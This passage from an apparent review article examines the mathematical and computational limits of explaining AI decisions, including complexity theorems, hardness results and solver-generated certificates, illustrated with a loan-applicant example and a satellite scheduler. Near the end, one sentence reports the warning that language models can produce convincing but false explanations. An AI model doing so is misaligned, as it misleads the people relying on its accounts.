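Randomness makes outputs complex without making a model hard to explain. Imagine 10,000 borrowers who each toss a fair coin to decide whether to repay. The list of results has a complexity of about 10,000 bits. The best possible model gives each result a probability of one half, so its total log loss is also 10,000 bits. The loss alone satisfies the inequality, and saying that every borrower has a 50% chance of repaying explains the model completely.

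The limit matters when the correct outputs are predictable but follow no short rule. Suzuki and Wang give the extreme example of a task whose correct answer is always the same long, patternless string. A perfect model has no log loss on this task, so a complete explanation has to be about as long as the string. A more ordinary example is a model that can give the postcode of every street in a country. A complete explanation of this model has to contain the postcodes in some form.

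Language models have learned many facts like these, so the limit probably matters for them. But no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, and Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that real language tasks are highly complex. Their evidence is that text generation did not work well until developers built very large models.

The limit barely constrains explanations of a single loan decision. A very short program can print "approve" or "decline", so C(y | x) is never more than a small constant. By the paper's definition, "the model gives a 70% probability to declining this application" is a completely faithful explanation of a language model's recommendation, though it would not satisfy an applicant. The limit could apply more strongly to an explanation of how the model treats thousands of applicants. Even then, much of the complexity in who repays comes from chance events such as illness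 and job loss, and this adds to the log loss rather than to the complexity of the explanation.

The theorem also does not rule out partial explanations. A lender can tell the declined applicant that monthly debts of £1,061 would have led to approval, which is correct but describes only part of the model. Suzuki and Wang recommend such explanations, which cover only what matters for the application. They also want regulators to assume that no explanation of AI will ever be completely faithful. That goes too far, because the lender's points table is short and describes its own behaviour completely.

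### Simpler explanations and their errors

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the model, such as a short decision tree that imitates an ensemble of 500 trees. Rao proves that if the stand-in's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes it) is lower than the model's by more than a constant, the two must disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the stand-in's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model could not be that much more complex.

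This is a formal version of Rudin's argument that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself. It also distinguishes complexity from size. A neural network with thousands of weights might have learned only the lender's points table, which would then explain its decisions perfectly, and the lender can't rule this out by counting the weights.

Showing that a stand-in disagrees with the model on at least one input is also a weak result, because the stand-in might be wrong about only one applicant in a billion. Rao finds much larger errors for models with no pattern. If a model's yes-or-no answer for each combination of features is random, a stand-in much shorter than the full list of answers will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong. Rao states this for stand-ins nearly as long as the list, but the proof works only for those up to about 18% of the list's length.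 Credit models do have patterns, so a lender cannot get an error rate from either result.

Explaining a whole model generally takes more space than explaining one case. Rao considers models whose output cannot jump, so that a small change in the features changes the score by a limited amount. A table can describe such a model approximately by dividing every feature into bands and listing a score for each combination. With ten bands per feature, two features need 100 entries, and twelve need a trillion. The length of the description grows at most in proportion to

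(L / δ)^d × log(L / δ)

where L is the model's greatest steepness, δ is the largest error allowed and d is the number of features. This is an upper limit based on one way of describing a model, and many models have far shorter descriptions. A linear formula with twelve features needs only thirteen numbers. Real applicants also don't fill every combination. If their twelve features vary in only three independent ways, about 1,000 entries may be enough.

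A local explanation needs to cover only people similar to one applicant. In the one-line credit score, where each extra pound of weekly income adds half a point, "about 550, give or take 5" is correct for anyone who earns between £690 and £710. Rao's proof that local explanations remain short holds only for small groups, although Rao claims the result for much wider ones. For a wider group, the proof relies on a program that returns the right score for each subgroup without storing those scores, which the program could do only by using the model.

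Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Regulators would have to limit how complex AI systems may be, accept some error in the explanations, or stop requiring that people can understand them. The proof shows only that a readable approximation of a sufficiently complex model is wrong for at least one input. Whether the error is negligible depends on how often it affects real applicants, which the theorem does not estimate.

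Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be impossible to satisfy because it requires both accuracy and interpretable output. But the Article does not require a simpler model that matches the system's output on every input.

Rao advises regulators to set both a maximum complexity and a maximum error, because a rule that demands "full explainability" with no error may be impossible to satisfy. For example, a supervisor could require a one-page table that agrees with the lender's model on 99% of last year's applications. The lender could then test whether such a table exists for its model, or at least whether it can find one.

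### Questions that take too long to answer

A short and faithful explanation may exist and still take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to answer particular questions about them.

One of these questions concerns sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that settle the decision whatever values the other features take. The declined applicant is 50 points short, and could gain up to 90 more points on debt-to-income ratio, 40 on income and 30 on missed payments.

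- If only the debt ratio stays at 42%, the other two features could still add 70 points, which would be enough for approval. The ratio is therefore not a sufficient reason by itself.
- If the debt ratio and the missed payment both stay as they are, income could add only 40 points, so the lender would decline the application whatever the income. These two features are a sufficient reason.
- The debt ratio and income are also a sufficient reason, because a clean payment record would add only 30 points.

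The model adds the points together, so a program can find a smallest sufficient reason by fixing the features that could still add the most points. This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network, where the effect of one feature can depend on all the others.

The table summarises the results for models with yes-or-no features. "Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method is fast in every case, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

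| Question about a decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular features settle it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many of the possible applicants who share these features would be approved? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

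The entry "harder still" means that the question would probably remain hard even for a machine that could answer the first two instantly.

These results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks. They don't show whether trees or linear models are better, since each beats the other in one row. Barceló and colleagues also prove that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. They don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, which usually depends on what people can understand.

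The size of the model matters greatly in practice. With 12 yes-or-no features, a program can answer every question in the table by trying all 4,096 combinations. With 60 features there are more than 10¹⁸ combinations, and a computer trying a billion per second would need over 36 years. Hardness is therefore a minor problem for a lender with a dozen simple features, but a serious one for a model that reads documents or hundreds of variables. These are also worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse.

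Even when a model looks readable, explanations of its decisions can be hard to compute. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports that finding the features whose change would reverse one decision is fast for trees but hard for decision lists and decision sets, which consist of if-then rules. For a single tree, a program can also quickly find a sufficient reason (a set of feature values that guarantees the decision) from which no feature can be dropped. This is hard for a random forest, in which many trees vote, according to work cited in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025).

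Explaining a single decision can be easier or harder than explaining all of a model's decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that it is easier for linear models, because a program can quickly find features that settle one decision, while finding features that settle every possible decision is hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows the opposite under a looser standard, in which the chosen features only have to settle the decision with a certain probability, such as 95%. Under that standard, finding a set with no unnecessary features is hard for a single applicant, even if the model is a decision tree, but fast for any model, including a neural network, when the probability is averaged over a fixed set of past applicants.

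The difference arises because adding a feature to the set can lower the probability of the decision. Suppose the lender declines 90% of applicants with high debt ratios, but only 70% of those who also have clean payment records. If a declined applicant has both, adding the payment record to the explanation lowers the probability of refusal from 90% to 70%. A program that searches for the best set therefore can't assume that a larger set is at least as good.

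Bassan and colleagues prove that this never happens to the average over all applicants. A program can start with every feature, drop them one at a time while the average stays above 95%, and stop when it can't drop another. An auditor could use this to find a set of features guaranteed to settle nearly all of a lender's past decisions. The guarantee would cover only the applicants in the dataset and would not explain any one refusal.

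### The missing answer key

We can guarantee that an explanation is faithful only if we can check it. Rerunning the model with a changed input is enough to check a counterfactual, but not to check that income contributed 0.225 to an applicant's predicted risk. That figure depends on which group the applicant is compared with, and nothing in the model determines which group gives income's real contribution.

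When researchers know the correct explanation, it is usually because they invented the data or built the network themselves. A method that passes a test under these conditions may still fail on a lender's real model. Better software would not solve every problem, because some of the limits are mathematical. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that common attribution methods cannot reliably show how changing an input would affect a model's output, and Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of features can always be faithful, stable and complete.

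It is even harder to guarantee that the recipient can use an explanation, because that depends on the person as well as the model. In Truong and colleagues' model of the search for common ground, an AI system that knew ten times as many concepts as a loan officer, but shared the same ones with the applicant, would need ten times as many attempts on average to find common ground. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but false explanations, and that people who run out of time may simply trust them.

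A lender could test its letters on real applicants and promise, for example, that nine out of ten understand them. This would be useful, but it would not guarantee that every applicant understands. It also would not show that the letters lead to better decisions, since in several experiments explanations did not help people catch an AI system's mistakes.

### Explanations that come with a proof

Some narrower guarantees are possible. For the points table, arithmetic proves that the debt ratio and the missed payment are a sufficient reason for the refusal. For a decision tree, a program can check every endpoint that an applicant with those two features could reach.

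For tree ensembles and neural networks, researchers use software that searches for a counterexample to an explanation and can prove that none exists. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* describes using SMT solvers, which are general tools for logical problems, on tree ensembles, and specialised verifiers on neural networks. A lender could use such software to check whether the model would approve any possible applicant with a debt ratio of 42% and one missed payment. If the software proves that it would not, those two facts are certain to be enough for a rejection. But the hardness results still apply, so the software may take too long on a large model.

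This kind of proof has to cover every possible applicant, however unlikely. Sufficient reasons can therefore become very large or uninformative, as Bassan and colleagues point out. An explanation that had to hold for every combination of values of 200 features might list most of the features.

A proven reason can also mislead. As long as the debt ratio stayed at 42% and the missed payment remained on record, no income would have led to approval. An applicant could conclude from this that a raise would not help, but a large enough raise would also lower the ratio and lead to approval. Two sufficient reasons of the same size also apply to this applicant, and the proof gives the lender no basis for choosing between them.

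Systems that make decisions by solving an explicit set of rules allow more informative proofs. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) develops such proofs for software that schedules satellites to photograph places on Earth. For each image a customer orders, the software must find a satellite that passes over the target, has room to store the image and can later send it to a ground station. An operator may want to know why the software rejected an order.

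The method forces the rejected order into the schedule and runs the solver to look for a valid plan. If none exists, it removes the rules one at a time. If there is still no valid plan without a rule, the method discards that rule, because it wasn't needed to block the order. If removing the rule makes a valid plan possible, the method puts it back. The remaining rules are the certificate. Together they block the order, and removing any one of them would make it possible. If a valid plan exists but the software chose another, the explanation instead lists the orders the software would have to drop and the value that would be lost.

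Khan tested this on three satellites, ten orders and a single ground station in Svalbard. Two of the satellites never passed within range of the station. The third did, but it had only 1.6 GB of free storage and each image needed 1.8 GB. Seven of the orders were impossible. Their certificates cited 15 rules in total, all of which passed Khan's checks. In all seven cases, changing the conditions identified in the certificate made the order possible. Eight runs with different random settings gave the same explanations.

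The certificates also provided known correct answers, which are usually missing when explanations are evaluated. Khan used them to grade a simpler tool that inspected the finished schedule without access to the solver. For two of the seven orders, this tool cited the lack of a ground-station link as well as the real cause, storage, so an operator who paid for an extra link would have gained nothing.

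Three other orders were impossible for two reasons, because a missing link ruled out two satellites and a lack of storage ruled out the third. The tool reported only the missing link, which Khan considers the more serious failure, but fixing either problem would have made these orders possible. The operator would not have known that freeing some storage was an option, which matters if it is cheaper than arranging another link.

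Generating the certificates took 0.44 seconds in total for this small test. In larger simulated cases with 10 satellites, the time per certificate rose from 0.18 seconds with 25 orders to 11.3 seconds with 200 orders, and the whole 200-order batch took 14 minutes. Khan checked correctness on only one test case, which was designed to produce these conflicts, and has not tested whether the certificates help operators. Removing rules in a different order could also produce a different but also valid certificate for the same rejection.

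A lender could use this method for the explicit rules in its decision. A certificate could prove that the cut-off alone led to a refusal, or that the rule on recent bankruptcies would have blocked the application whatever the score. If a neural network calculated the score, the certificate would take that number as given, as Khan's certificates do with the cloud forecast. The certificate would also count the £300 loan as a real debt.
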